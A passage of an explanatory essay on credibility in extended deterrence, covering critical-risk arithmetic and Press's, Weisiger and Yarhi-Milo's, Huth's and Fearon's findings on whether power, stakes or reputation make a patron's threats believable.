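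Snyder and Paul Diesing applied this kind of reasoning to diplomatic crises in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977). They defined resolve as "the maximum risk of bargaining breakdown" that a party will accept in standing firm (quoted in Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, 2021). That maximum is the party's critical risk.

A simplified model shows how the ally's value, the losses from war and the odds of success combine. It leaves out a good deal, and the notation is not Snyder and Diesing's. Let V be the patron's loss if the ally falls, c its loss from the fighting itself, and p the chance that war saves the ally. When the challenger makes its demand, the patron can concede and lose V, or stand firm. If it stands firm and the challenger backs down, the patron loses nothing. If the challenger doesn't back down, there is a war, and the patron loses c, plus V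 if the war fails to save the ally. Its average loss from war is therefore c + (1 − p)V.

Let q be the chance that standing firm leads to war. Standing firm has an expected cost of q times (c + (1 − p)V), and the patron should do it as long as that is less than V. The two are equal when:

critical risk = V / (c + (1 − p)V)

A result above 1 counts as 1. This happens when c is less than pV, which means that the patron would rather fight than give up the ally. It therefore doesn't need Schelling's techniques to make its threat credible.

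Here is what happens with some invented numbers:

| Case | V | c | p | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 95 | 0.5 | 10% |
| The ally is worth half as much | 5 | 95 | 0.5 | 5.1% |
| War costs half as much | 10 | 47.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Both | 5 | 47.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| War is certain to save the ally | 10 | 95 | 1 | 10.5% |

In the baseline case, the patron stands firm if it thinks the chance of war is below 10 percent and concedes if it thinks the chance is higher. Halving the ally's value roughly halves the risk the patron will accept, and halving the cost of war roughly doubles it. If both happen, nothing changes. What matters, apart from the chance of success, is how the cost of war compares with the value of the ally. (A lead in AI could push both numbers down at once.)

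This approach gives no general reason to rank stakes above power. Doubling an ally's value has the same effect on critical risk as halving the patron's losses in a war. Whichever varies more across the cases being compared explains more. In Schelling's comparison of California with France, only the stakes varied. The American guarantee to Europe, by contrast, looked solid in 1950 and doubtful in 1960, though Europe's value had not changed much. The losses the United States would suffer in a war had risen enormously, because the Soviet Union had acquired bombers and was acquiring missiles that could reach it.

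The last row of the table shows that raising the chance of saving the ally from a half to a certainty hardly changes the risk of war the patron will accept, because the war is so much worse than losing the ally. In a small war, the chance of success matters far more. If war would cost the patron only 4, a patron with an even chance of saving an ally worth 10 would prefer to fight. With a one in ten chance, it would no longer choose war outright, but it would accept a risk of war of up to 77 percent.

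The challenger has a critical risk too. If it would gain G by taking the protégé and a war would cost it k, the same steps give G / (k + pG). Comparing the two sides' critical risks gives the balance of resolve. Suppose that war would cost each side 1,000, that the ally is worth 10 to the patron and 20 to the challenger, and that the odds in a war are even. The patron will then accept a risk of about 1 percent and the challenger about 2 percent. When war would be equally ruinous for both, the balance of resolve is almost the same as the balance of interests. People have this situation in mind when they say that the side that cares more will win. The two balances can differ widely when war would hurt one side much less than the other. If the ally is worth 10 to each side, but the patron's cost of war falls from the baseline to 47.5 and the challenger's rises to 190, the patron will accept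 a risk of 19 percent and the challenger only about 5.

The formula can also include Ellsberg's forfeits. Suppose that by backing down the baseline patron would lose 5 in trust elsewhere, on top of the 10 that the ally is worth, but that it would not lose this trust by fighting and failing. Its critical risk then rises from 10 to 15 percent. The same reasoning explains the American attachment to Quemoy. Given this arithmetic, critics of Schelling can fairly ask whether a forfeit that a government deliberately creates is ever large compared with the losses from a nuclear war.

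### Does the more resolved side win?

The state with the higher critical risk may not prevail, though several early models of nuclear crises concluded that it would. Robert Powell found their reasoning faulty in two papers of the late 1980s. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* gives resolve and critical risk a firmer mathematical basis by modelling a crisis as a series of moves in which a state doesn't know how resolved its opponent is. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, neither side knows the other's resolve, and the more resolved state may lose. A state may even become less likely to win as its resolve increases.

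The more resolved state might lose because it overestimates its opponent's resolve. For example, a patron that would accept a 10 percent risk may give up early against a challenger that would accept only 5 percent, if it believes the challenger's limit is probably 15. The finding that more resolve can mean fewer wins may come partly from which challengers start crises. If a patron is known to be very determined, mildly interested challengers stay away, and those that do start a crisis are the hardest to face down. The patron would then win a smaller share of its crises, but its ally would benefit from facing fewer of them. Powell also found that reducing misperception may make a crisis less stable, so better information about an ally's value does not always help.

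The formula also treats the cost of war and the chance of winning as fixed when the crisis begins. In practice a state chooses how much force to use, and more force can improve its chances on the battlefield while making nuclear escalation more likely. In a later model, Powell included this choice and found that the challenger uses less military power when the balance of resolve is more likely to favour the defender. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, published in 2025, takes up the same point from Schelling and models two states that would risk a conventional war over something but would not deliberately start a nuclear war over it. If this is right, a patron's stakes can protect an ally in a way that the formula misses. The challenger may still attack, but with a smaller force that the ally has a better chance of stopping.

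### Being abandoned and being dragged in

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, turned to what allies fear from each other. A state risks abandonment, in which its ally fails to keep its promise, and entrapment, in which its ally drags it into a war over interests it does not share. Snyder credited these terms to Michael Mandelbaum.

Reducing the risk of abandonment increases the risk of entrapment, and vice versa. A firm promise makes the protégé worry less about abandonment, but the protégé may then become more stubborn or aggressive towards its neighbours, which raises the patron's risk of entrapment. A vague promise can restrain the protégé, but the protégé may look for other allies. A firm promise also gives the patron more influence over its adversary but less over its protégé, and the patron can't easily tell them different things because each may hear what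 it says to the other.

Snyder illustrated this with Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary before the First World War. Grey understood that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia were frightening Germany, but he did little about it because he feared losing both friends if he conciliated Germany. In the crisis of 1914 he eventually warned Germany clearly that Britain could not stay neutral, but too late to affect what Germany did. The historian Luigi Albertini thought Grey could have prevented the war by taking a clear position earlier, but A. J. P. Taylor disagreed.

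How much a state fears abandonment depends a lot on how much each ally needs the other. According to Snyder, before 1914 France tightened its alliance with Russia by promising Russia more, but tightened its connection with Britain by getting Britain to promise more. He explains the difference by dependence. Russia was the less dependent ally in the first relationship and France in the second, which gave them the bargaining power. Snyder developed the argument into a full theory in *Alliance politics* (1997), where he examined 22 episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914.

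A patron that depends less on its ally has a harder time convincing others that it will defend that ally. Because it would lose little if the alliance ended, it can threaten to leave. The protégé knows this and has no good way to punish it for leaving. Both the protégé and a challenger may therefore suspect that the patron will leave, even if it has no intention of doing so.

Snyder distinguished two kinds of dependence, and a guarantee can rest on either. A state depends on an ally directly if it needs the ally's help to defend itself, and indirectly if it has a strategic interest in keeping the ally out of a rival's hands. The stronger partner in an alliance usually has less direct and more indirect dependence. Western Europe needed American help to defend itself against the Soviet Union. The United States needed Danish or Belgian help far less, but it did not want Soviet power to extend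 to the Atlantic.

Both sorts add to V in the formula. Direct help also affects the other terms, because an ally with useful bases and a good army makes a war over its territory easier to win and reduces the patron's losses.

### Why did American guarantees last?

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that superpowers in a two-power world need their allies less than the great powers of 1914 did. When several powers are similar in size, losing one partner can be a disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on their own resources, so neither had to follow an ally into a war or change its strategy to please one.

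Cold War events fit this fairly well. When Britain and France sent troops to Egypt in 1956, the United States opposed its two main allies, and they had to withdraw. When France left NATO's military structure in 1966, the alliance carried on. Yamashita cites an argument that France's departure made it easier to agree on a new strategy.

The United States kept its guarantee to Western Europe throughout the Cold War, although Waltz's argument implied that American promises should have been doubtful and that the country might have been expected to drop some of the larger ones. Snyder, who said that Waltz had influenced him considerably, explained this by the structure of the conflict. The West Europeans had no alternative ally, and the United States had an interest in containing Soviet power whether or not it liked them. He thought that this would have kept them allied even without a shared culture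 or ideology. He also thought that NATO's disputes in the early 1980s went on for so long largely because its members could quarrel without putting the alliance in real danger.

This is a good explanation of the Cold War, but it is consistent with Waltz only if losing an ally's help is different from letting a rival conquer it. A patron can have little need for an ally's help and still have a strong interest in keeping a rival from taking it. When France left NATO's military structure, the Soviet Union did not gain French industry. A Soviet conquest of France would have been a much greater loss because it would have given Moscow that industry.

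The period after 1991 is harder for Snyder's theory to explain. The Soviet Union was gone, and so was the American interest in containing it, yet NATO survived and took in new members. The ratio in the formula offers one explanation. The value of holding Europe against a rival had fallen, but so had the likely damage from a war with a much weaker Russia. If both fell by about the same proportion, the guarantee would have been roughly as believable as before. A simpler explanation is that a promise is easy to keep when nobody challenges it, so the treaty's survival is only weak evidence that the patron would have fought for it.

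### Values that nobody can see

The main problem with this account is that nobody can observe V, and a government may not be sure of its own. Ellsberg conceded that estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective, and called successful blackmail an art. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, the adversary dilemma also arises because a state presumably knows its own preferences but not its opponent's, and so cannot be sure what game it is playing.

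The mistakes don't have to be large to matter. Suppose the baseline patron, which would accept a 10 percent risk, faces a challenger that would accept 7 percent. If the challenger thinks the ally is worth 5 to the patron instead of 10, it will estimate the patron's limit at about 5 percent, below its own, and may start a crisis. It would make the same error if it judged the ally's value correctly but thought war would do the patron twice as much harm as it really would. Misjudging a patron's strength can therefore be as dangerous as misjudging its interests, though it is usually easier to correct.

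What a state values can also change, and leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. For a guarantee meant to last for decades, the relevant V is that of a future president.

An ally's value to its patron can change quickly. The American withdrawal from South Korea in 1949 suggests that Washington did not value the country very highly. When the North invaded in June 1950, President Truman sent American forces to fight within days. The invasion had raised South Korea's deterrent value, because Washington now thought that Moscow and others were watching, although the country's wealth and harbours were no better than before. A challenger that relied in July on a correct estimate from May would have underestimated the American stake.

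The formula also assumes that the challenger can avoid a war by backing down, but challengers sometimes doubt this. Cebul and colleagues argue that greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so. They cite research by Thomas Christensen on Mao Zedong, who took the American advance into North Korea in October 1950 as proof of aggressive intentions and dismissed later American assurances. A challenger that expects to be attacked whatever it does sees no added risk of war in standing firm, so the patron's high critical risk will not deter it. A patron that gains a great deal of power may therefore deter less well than the formula implies, unless it can also convince its rivals that it won't attack them if they leave its allies alone.

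Researchers can also go wrong by inferring how much the United States valued a country from whether it fought for it. They can say that it must have valued South Korea highly because it fought there, and Hungary less because it stayed out, but this reasoning can explain any outcome and so tests nothing. A researcher has to establish what each side thought the stakes and the military odds were before either knew how the crisis would end, using sources such as the private records of the officials who had to decide whether to believe a threat.

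## What did Press find when he studied how leaders judged threats?

Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, used records of that kind to test a belief, shared by Schelling and many American presidents, that if a country breaks its word in one place, nobody will trust its word elsewhere. For his thesis, Press read American and British government papers from the crises over Berlin and Cuba. He later added German decisions of the 1930s in an article and in his book *Calculating Credibility* (2005).

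The theory Press called "past actions" holds that leaders judge an enemy's credibility by its history of keeping or breaking commitments. His own "current calculus" theory holds that they look at the present situation. In a review of Press's article, Kyung Won Suh explains that under this theory leaders ask whether the adversary has the forces to carry out its threat and get what it wants, and whether the interests at stake are worth what it would probably lose. If the answer to both is yes, leaders should believe the threat, even from a government that has bluffed before.

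Both theories concern what leaders believe, which they seldom reveal in public. Press therefore relied on official records and set aside statements made to persuade an audience, as HuffPost explains. If past actions theory is right, officials should bring up the adversary's record in private, and the adversary's credibility should fall after each bluff. If current calculus is right, they should talk about forces and interests, and credibility should rise and fall with those. The method has a weakness, because officials also try to persuade each other. For example, a general who opposes a war has a motive to tell his colleagues that the enemy will fight.

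Press chose cases that should have favored past actions theory. The same governments faced each other several times in a few years over similar disputes, so each side's past behavior was recent and obviously relevant. If leaders ignored it in these cases, they would be unlikely to consider how a country had behaved in an unrelated dispute on another continent.

### German judgements of Britain and France

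The German cases are the crises over Austria and the Sudetenland in 1938 and over Poland in 1939. Britain and France had done nothing when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936. They accepted the annexation of Austria in March 1938, and at Munich that September they agreed that Germany could have the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Past actions theory predicts that German leaders would doubt British and French threats from the start and doubt them more after each retreat. Current calculus predicts that whether German leaders believed the threats would depend on the military balance and on what Britain and France had at stake.

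In 1938 many senior Germans thought the military balance was heavily against them, and they took the danger of a wider war seriously despite the Allies' record. In November 1937 Hitler had told his commanders that Germany might absorb Austria and Czechoslovakia as early as 1938. According to The New York Review of Books, their lack of enthusiasm displeased him, and within months he had replaced his two top generals and his foreign minister. Some doubts remained. Prosecutors at Nuremberg pointed to an August 1938 entry in General Alfred Jodl's diary, which appears in a transcript published by PHDN, as a sign of the generals' worries.

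Hitler himself thought that Britain and France were badly prepared for war, and he dismissed their threats. He and his generals had watched the same Allied retreats, so their different views of Allied strength can explain why they disagreed in a way that the Allies' record cannot.

The historian Williamson Murray, whose work Langworth introduces, found that the military balance shifted enormously in Germany's favour after Munich. By 1939 German leaders dismissed the threat to fight for Poland, even though Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland and would lose more face by abandoning it than it had lost over the Sudetenland. If only stakes mattered, the threat should have become more believable, so the German case is evidence that capability matters.

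The German case is weaker evidence against reputation. Between 1938 and 1939, Britain and France lost ground militarily and also backed down again, so both theories predict that Germans would believe them less. Choosing between the theories therefore depends on the reasons German leaders gave, which were mixed. In a speech to his commanders on 22 August 1939, Hitler called his enemies little worms and said he had seen them at Munich. He also argued that Britain could send at most three divisions to the continent.

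Suh also objects to how Press uses the balance of power. He reads current calculus as a theory about the real balance, but thinks Press explains Hitler's confidence in 1938 by the balance Hitler perceived. If a historian can use whichever balance fits, no case could prove the theory wrong. Perceptions certainly varied. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders thought the balance had already shifted to Germany by 1936, yet many German officers still thought the opposite during the Sudetenland crisis two years later. Press can fairly answer that credibility is a belief and that beliefs about power ought to shape it. But then he needs evidence of how strong Hitler thought the Allies were, separate from the evidence that Hitler expected them to back down.

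### American and British judgements of Soviet threats

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin and let it become a demilitarised "free city". If they refused, he said, he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany and hand it control of the routes into the city. He let the deadline pass without doing either, then set another in June 1961 and dropped it in October.

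Past actions theory predicts that each lapsed Soviet deadline should have made the next threat less believable, while current calculus theory predicts that Soviet threats should have become more believable as Soviet military power grew. Press found that Soviet credibility grew in Washington and London between 1958 and 1962.

Press's most striking example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which he and his Dartmouth colleague Jennifer Lind described in a 2013 article for Foreign Policy, excerpted in This Is Zionism's *Red lines and red herrings* (2013). Senior American officials were sure that Khrushchev would answer any forceful move against Cuba with an immediate attack on Berlin. He had spent four years setting deadlines and letting them pass, but this had not made them less afraid of him. According to Press and Lind, NATO leaders asked whether he could carry out such an attack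 and whether it would serve his interests.

In that crisis, the Soviet Union was the patron, Cuba was the protégé and the United States was the potential attacker. Soviet forces could not have held an island ninety miles from Florida against an American invasion, but they could have taken West Berlin, and the Americans believed they would. A patron can apparently protect a protégé it cannot defend if it can hurt the potential attacker elsewhere.

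But Soviet power did not grow by every measure. In September 1961 American intelligence sharply reduced its estimate of how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. Anyone counting only those missiles would have expected Washington to take Soviet threats less seriously in 1962. A defender of Press could reasonably reply that the Soviet army still surrounded West Berlin and that a handful of missiles would have been enough to destroy several American cities. Still, anyone proposing a theory based on power should specify in advance which kind counts.

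The officials who ignored Khrushchev's record worried constantly about their own. Eisenhower and Kennedy saw American credibility as at stake in Berlin, and a failure there could have disrupted NATO, according to *The Berlin Crisis*, the National Security Archive's introduction to some 3,000 documents. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*, Press notes that leaders assume the enemy will judge them by their past conduct, although they do not judge the enemy that way. The magazine suggests that leaders may see foreign governments as inherently more aggressive and less rational than their own.

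The Dish's *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (2013) quotes a summary of other historical work that supports Press. During the Korean War, Dean Acheson feared that Chinese leaders thought the United States too feeble to make a stand, but Mao believed that the Americans meant to destroy his revolution. The political scientist Ted Hopf found that Soviet officials did not think the United States irresolute for abandoning Vietnam. They were surprised that it had sacrificed so much for a country that mattered so little to it. But their surprise suggests that they had learned from American conduct that the United States would sometimes fight harder than its interests seemed to justify.

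### Can these cases separate power from stakes?

Press's case studies can separate the effects of power and stakes only to a limited extent, because he designed them to compare past conduct with present conditions and counted both power and stakes as present conditions. To find out which matters more, a researcher needs cases in which one changed and the other did not.

The Polish crisis comes closest, since Allied power fell relative to Germany's while the British stake probably rose. Berlin is less helpful because Soviet nuclear forces and the Soviet interest in the city both grew in the years after 1958, the latter because East Germans were leaving through West Berlin in huge numbers. Either change could explain why Soviet threats became more believable. The Wall stopped most of the flight in August 1961 and made the problem less urgent, yet the Americans still believed the threat a year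 later, which might count in favour of power. But an American attack on Cuba would have given Khrushchev a new reason to act, to avenge an ally.

Press's theory mixes power and interests. To judge whether an adversary's interests justify the losses from fighting, a leader has to estimate those losses, which depend on both sides' forces. In the formula for critical risk, the first of Press's questions concerns p, the chance that fighting succeeds, and the second compares V, the value of the ally, with c, the losses from war. Unlike the formula, Press treats power and interests as separate requirements. This is plausible at the extremes, since nobody expects a strong state to fight for nothing or a helpless one to win. But it doesn't settle what a challenger will believe about a patron that grows much stronger while its interest in the ally shrinks but does not disappear.

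### Could past conduct matter even if nobody mentions it?

The most serious criticism of Press comes from *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015). It argues that he looked for reputation in the wrong place, because a country's past conduct affects what others think its interests are. If a government gives up an island without a fight, foreigners conclude that it does not care much about islands. Years later, an official may tell his cabinet that this government has little interest in its remaining islands, without mentioning how he came to think so. A historian reading the minutes would record an argument about interests and miss that it was based on reputation.

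Timing makes this more likely. Once a crisis has begun, leaders talk about what is new, such as the other side's mobilisation or its latest diplomatic note. They have usually already taken the other side's record into account. Past conduct should therefore matter most for general deterrence, when a challenger is deciding whether to start a crisis.

Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 illustrates the argument. Argentine leaders did not expect Britain to fight for the islands. The foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, thought Britain had preferred to make deals ever since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia. The Argentines discussed Britain's record before the invasion. Someone who studied only the weeks between the landing and the arrival of the British fleet would find them saying that Britain did not value the islands enough, and might conclude that reputation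 had played no part.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo then tested the idea on 2,332 militarised incidents between states from 1816 to 2001. They counted a country as having backed down if it yielded in a dispute without using force. A retreat counted fully in the following year and then lost a tenth of its weight each year.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country that had backed down the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not backed down in ten years. The ratio fell but stayed above two when they allowed for the fact that some countries get into more disputes and so have more chances to yield. When they left out challenges from the state that had won the concession, the increase was about 60 percent, so other states seem to have drawn conclusions too. A change of leader did not eliminate the effect. Standing firm also seemed to help,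 since countries that had not won a fight in the past ten years were 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than those that had won one the year before.

The effect was largest for territory. A country that had backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge the next year. Backing down over something else had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. This counts against the strong version of Schelling's argument about linked promises.

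A figure as high as fifteen also suggests another explanation. Countries often give up territory because they are weaker in that area or care less about it, and neither condition is likely to disappear within a year. A challenger that challenges again may be responding to the same facts that caused the first retreat, as current calculus would predict. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for national military and economic strength, distance, alliances and type of government, but not for the value of the disputed land or the balance of forces around it. The result for backing down held when they compared each pair of countries with itself over time. That comparison removes the effect of differences that never change, but it would not remove the effect of a border quarrel that flared up for a decade and then died down.

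Press had conceded in his book that if a leader used an adversary's record to judge its interests or its power, this would be evidence that reputations matter. The disagreement is about whether leaders do this, and his best reply comes from Berlin. If American officials had lowered their estimate of Soviet interests after each missed deadline, Soviet threats should have become less believable, even if nobody mentioned the deadlines. Instead, the threats became more believable. This does not prove that the bluffs did not hurt Khrushchev's credibility, because growing Soviet power may have hidden the damage.

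Press also limited his claim. In a passage quoted by Dartmouth, he wrote that power and interests drive credibility "at least during crises". With that limit, his finding is compatible with the statistics on who starts disputes. But he went further and concluded that countries that fought wars to build a reputation for resolve had wasted money and thousands of lives. To support that conclusion, he would have to show that their record did not affect challengers who were still deciding whether to start a crisis, but his cases cover leaders who were already in one.

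Many scholars have moved towards a middle position. One sceptic, replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks, accepted that past behaviour probably influences adversaries, but denied that the United States must therefore intervene in one country to coerce another. In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2021) describe several newer books as a step towards agreement that reputation matters under certain conditions.

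A newer study, Lupton's *A Reputation for Resolute Action* (2020), looks at Berlin from the Soviet side and finds that Eisenhower's early statements shaped how Khrushchev expected him to behave. Eisenhower could not confirm that impression when they met at Geneva in 1955, because Khrushchev thought Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was really in charge. This is evidence of a different kind of reputation from the one Press tested, since it grew out of speeches and a summit as well as promises kept or broken.

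### Milosevic, Saddam Hussein and Assad

Harvey and Mitton (2016), in *Fighting for Credibility*, object that past actions theory is a straw man, because they know of no prominent deterrence theorist who thinks that a country's record decides its credibility whatever its power and interests. By refuting that theory, Press showed that the record isn't the only thing that affects credibility, but not that it has no effect. Harvey and Mitton also doubt that we can learn much from the 1930s and the Cold War about crises between the United States and far weaker states, so they studied several such crises.

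Before the Kosovo war, the American envoy Richard Holbrooke warned the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic that he faced massive bombing. Milosevic replied that he was sure it would be "very polite". Harvey and Mitton trace his confidence partly to NATO's missed deadlines and limited air strikes in Bosnia. Milosevic also told the German foreign minister that he could stand a lot of death and the West could not. He gave in after NATO bombed for 78 days. Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake in 2003. He expected air strikes without an invasion, as in 1998, or an invasion that stopped short of Baghdad, as in 1991.

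Both men relied on the record and were misled. Challengers should therefore be careful with such evidence, but a patron still has to worry about the conclusions they actually draw. These cases may also show when past conduct matters most. Nobody doubted that NATO could defeat Serbia, so Milosevic could learn little about whether NATO would persist by comparing forces. He had to judge its will, and its past behaviour was some of the little evidence he had. In Berlin, the local balance favoured the Soviet Union and the nuclear danger was mutual, so officials had much more to discuss than Khrushchev's old deadlines.

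Harvey and Mitton's reading of Syria is less convincing. President Obama had warned the Syrian government in 2012 not to use chemical weapons. In August 2013 its forces killed about 1,400 people with sarin, and he threatened air strikes. Bashar al-Assad then agreed to give up his chemical arsenal. Harvey and Mitton credit this partly to the reputation that the United States had earned in Iraq. By their own count, however, it had failed to respond to eleven earlier chemical attacks in Syria. The most recent and relevant part of its record suggested that it would do nothing, and Assad gave way all the same, which suits Press at least as well. (The success was also incomplete, since Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017.)

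In a study of treaties that Harvey and Mitton cite, George Downs and Michael Jones argue that if NATO had failed in Kosovo, its promises to Western Europe would not have suffered much, because everyone knew that Western Europe mattered far more to its members. Only small states that thought NATO valued them about as much as Kosovo would have had reason to worry. On this view, a failure in one place mainly damages the credibility of promises where the stakes are similar.

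### How Press judges the guarantee to South Korea

Press has since applied his approach to a current guarantee, the American promise to defend South Korea. In their 2013 article, he and Lind argued that North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, would not see American restraint in Syria as permission to attack the South. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, they wrote that Kim would notice that Washington and Seoul had been allies for more than sixty years and that China's rise was drawing American attention to East Asia.

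Twelve years later they were much less confident. In *US-South Korea Nuclear Sharing*, Lind and Press (2025) argue that the American guarantee has lost credibility for two reasons. The first is that North Korea now has between 50 and 100 nuclear weapons and is close to being able to reach the American mainland reliably. Soon an American president will no longer be able to promise to retaliate for a nuclear attack on Seoul without putting American cities in danger. The second is that American politics has changed. President Trump takes a narrower view of the national interest than his predecessors did, and Lind and Press think voters may elect other leaders who doubt the value of allies.

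In the critical-risk formula, the cost of war has risen, and the value Washington places on the ally may have fallen. Lind and Press do not say which change matters more. They recommend a nuclear sharing agreement as a middle course between relying on the present guarantee and building a South Korean bomb.

Most of the evidence about whether people believe the American guarantee comes from South Korea, the ally it protects. Lind and Press cite a poll taken after the American and South Korean presidents announced new measures to strengthen the guarantee in April 2023. Only 39 percent of South Koreans thought that the United States would defend them with nuclear weapons. Hersman (2026), in *The Future of Extended Deterrence with South Korea*, describes a "persistent assurance deficit" among the South Korean public and political class. It is harder to know what Kim believes. Lind and Press say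 only that North Korean leaders may be drawing the same conclusion, and outsiders cannot read North Korean government papers of the kind Press used to build his theory.

Lind and Press also leave some room for the past in their own arguments. In 2013 they expected Kim to take note of a sixty-year alliance, and in 2025 they listed the blood the two countries had shed together among the things that might reassure South Koreans. They treat these facts about past conduct as signs of what South Korea is worth to the United States now. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think challengers reason the same way.

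## Do stakes or military power better explain the outcomes of past crises?

The documents that Press read come from a few governments in a handful of crises. To learn whether power or stakes usually decides the outcome, researchers have to measure both in the same way across many crises. The political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett assembled the best-known collection of crises in the 1980s, and other researchers reanalysed it for the next two decades.

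Huth and Russett collected 58 cases of extended immediate deterrence between 1885 and 1983. In each case, a challenger threatened a protégé, and a patron answered with a threat of its own. They counted the patron's threat as a success if the challenger then held back (34 cases) and a failure if it went ahead (24 cases). The terms "challenger", "protégé" and "patron" don't imply who was in the right. In one case from 1950, for example, the United States was the challenger, North Korea the protégé and China the patron, and China's threat failed.

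### Huth's measures of power and interest

Huth measured military power by comparing the two sides' forces already at the scene, the forces each could mobilise within a few months, and the industry, population and armed forces each could draw on in a long war. He also recorded whether the patron had nuclear weapons. He measured the patron's interests by whether it had an alliance with the protégé, how much of the protégé's weaponry it supplied, and how much the two traded. He measured the challenger's interests by whether it bordered the protégé, how many people lived in the protégé, and whether the protégé supplied it with strategic raw materials.

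Military power explained outcomes much better than interests did. According to James Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), Huth found that patrons were significantly more likely to succeed when they had the advantage in forces at the scene or in forces they could soon mobilise. Nuclear weapons, the resources for a long war, and the six measures of the interests at stake each had no statistically significant effect.

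Fearon's list of cases gives an idea of the size of the effect. The patron's threat worked in 16 of the 19 crises where the mobilisation balance favoured the patron more than average, and in 18 of the other 39.

Huth argued in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988) that a patron deters best when it can deny the challenger a quick and decisive victory. Generals want to avoid long wars, so troops who can stop an offensive in its first weeks deter them more than factories that would decide the war three years later. Stalin's insistence on speed in Korea fits this explanation well.

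The six measures of the states' interests were poor, so the result is weaker evidence for power than it appears. As Fearon points out, a populous protégé with valuable raw materials may matter to both the patron and the challenger, so its population and resources don't show which side had more at stake. The measures also leave out deterrent value, which was almost all of Quemoy's value.

Huth also found that threats worked better when the patron matched the challenger's military moves without exceeding them, and when it bargained firmly but left room for compromise. Some measures of the patron's interests had predicted success in his earlier study with Russett, but they no longer did once Huth included the patron's conduct during the crisis. He suggested that this conduct was a better guide to the patron's interests than trade or arms sales. If so, stakes did affect these crises, but their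 effect appears in the statistics as an effect of good bargaining.

### Interests in a whole region

Vesna Danilovic, a political scientist then at Texas A&M University, used a broader measure. In *The sources of threat credibility in extended deterrence* (2001), she studied major powers' attempts at deterrence between 1895 and 1985, and measured the powers' interests in the region where each dispute took place. Trade figures for Panama in 1903 would hardly have shown how much the United States wanted a canal there, but a measure of American interests in the region might have. Danilovic reports "strong and significant effects" of regional interests on both whether crises of extended immediate deterrence began and how they ended.

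Danilovic mainly tested interests against the commitment tactics that Schelling recommended. Other scholars had already studied relative capabilities at length, and she thought credible intentions were the harder problem. In her book, *When the stakes are high* (2002), she examined the balance of power in a separate chapter. She argued there that a major power's national interests set the limits within which other factors can matter. This implies that extra strength helps a patron with a real interest in the region but cannot make up for the lack of one.

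Huth and Danilovic may both be right, because they studied different sets of crises. In 20 of Huth and Russett's 58 cases, a minor power challenged a protégé of a major power, so the two sides were often very unequal. Danilovic studied disputes between major powers, whose strength varies less, so differences in power are less able to explain why some threats worked and others failed. Her result is therefore the better guide to a contest between two great powers, such as the United States and China over Taiwan. Huth's may be the better guide when the patron is far stronger than the challenger.

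### Challengers choose whom to threaten

Fearon thought Huth's approach had a deeper problem. Challengers choose which protégés to threaten, and they already know about the patron's alliances and armies when they choose. He thought this undermined researchers' assumption that whatever makes a patron's threat believable should also help it succeed.

In his model of a crisis, the challenger first decides whether to threaten the protégé. If it does, the patron decides whether to respond, for instance by mobilising troops. The challenger then decides whether to go ahead, and if it does, the patron decides whether to fight. Mobilising improves the patron's prospects in a war but also makes it harder for the patron to back down, so the challenger takes it as a sign that the patron may well fight.

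If each side knew exactly what the other would lose in a war, the patron's threats during a crisis would never work. A challenger that expected resistance would start a crisis only if it was willing to fight, so the threats would not stop it. Such threats can succeed only because the challenger was unsure at the start and learns something from the patron's response.

The challenger's initial estimate of the chance that the patron would fight depends on both stakes and military strength, as critical risk does. Suppose everyone knows the protégé is worth 20 to the patron, but only the patron knows what a war would cost it, and the challenger thinks any figure between 0 and 100 is equally likely. The patron would rather fight than give up the protégé if the war would cost it less than 20, so the challenger's initial estimate is 20 percent. If the protégé were worth 60, the estimate would be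 60 percent. If the protégé were still worth 20 but the patron was so strong that a war could not cost it more than 50, the estimate would be 40 percent. Fearon writes this ratio as a/k, where a is the value of the protégé to the patron and k is the highest possible cost of war. The mobilisation that follows changes the calculation.

When the estimate is high, opportunists stay away and only challengers who badly want the protégé start a crisis. They are hard to stop. When the estimate is low, many challengers try their luck, and most of them retreat if the patron turns out to be serious. These invented numbers show what a researcher would then see:

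| | Protégé the patron clearly values | Protégé of doubtful value |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to start a crisis | 100 | 100 |
| Challenges | 10 | 50 |
| Challenges that the patron answers with a threat | 10 | 10 |
| Challenger then backs down | 2 | 8 |
| Success rate of the patron's threats | 20% | 80% |
| Times the protégé is attacked or gives something up | 8 | 42 |

The clearly valued protégé is far safer, because challengers leave it alone 90 times out of 100. Huth and Russett's data include only challenges that the patron answered, so they would omit those 90 cases. A researcher with data like theirs would find that threats on behalf of this protégé mostly failed, and might wrongly conclude that strong interests are bad for deterrence.

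Fearon therefore predicted that signs of interest visible before a crisis, such as an alliance, would be associated with fewer crises but more failures in those that occur. He expected signs that appear only during the crisis to be associated with success, because they give the challenger new information.

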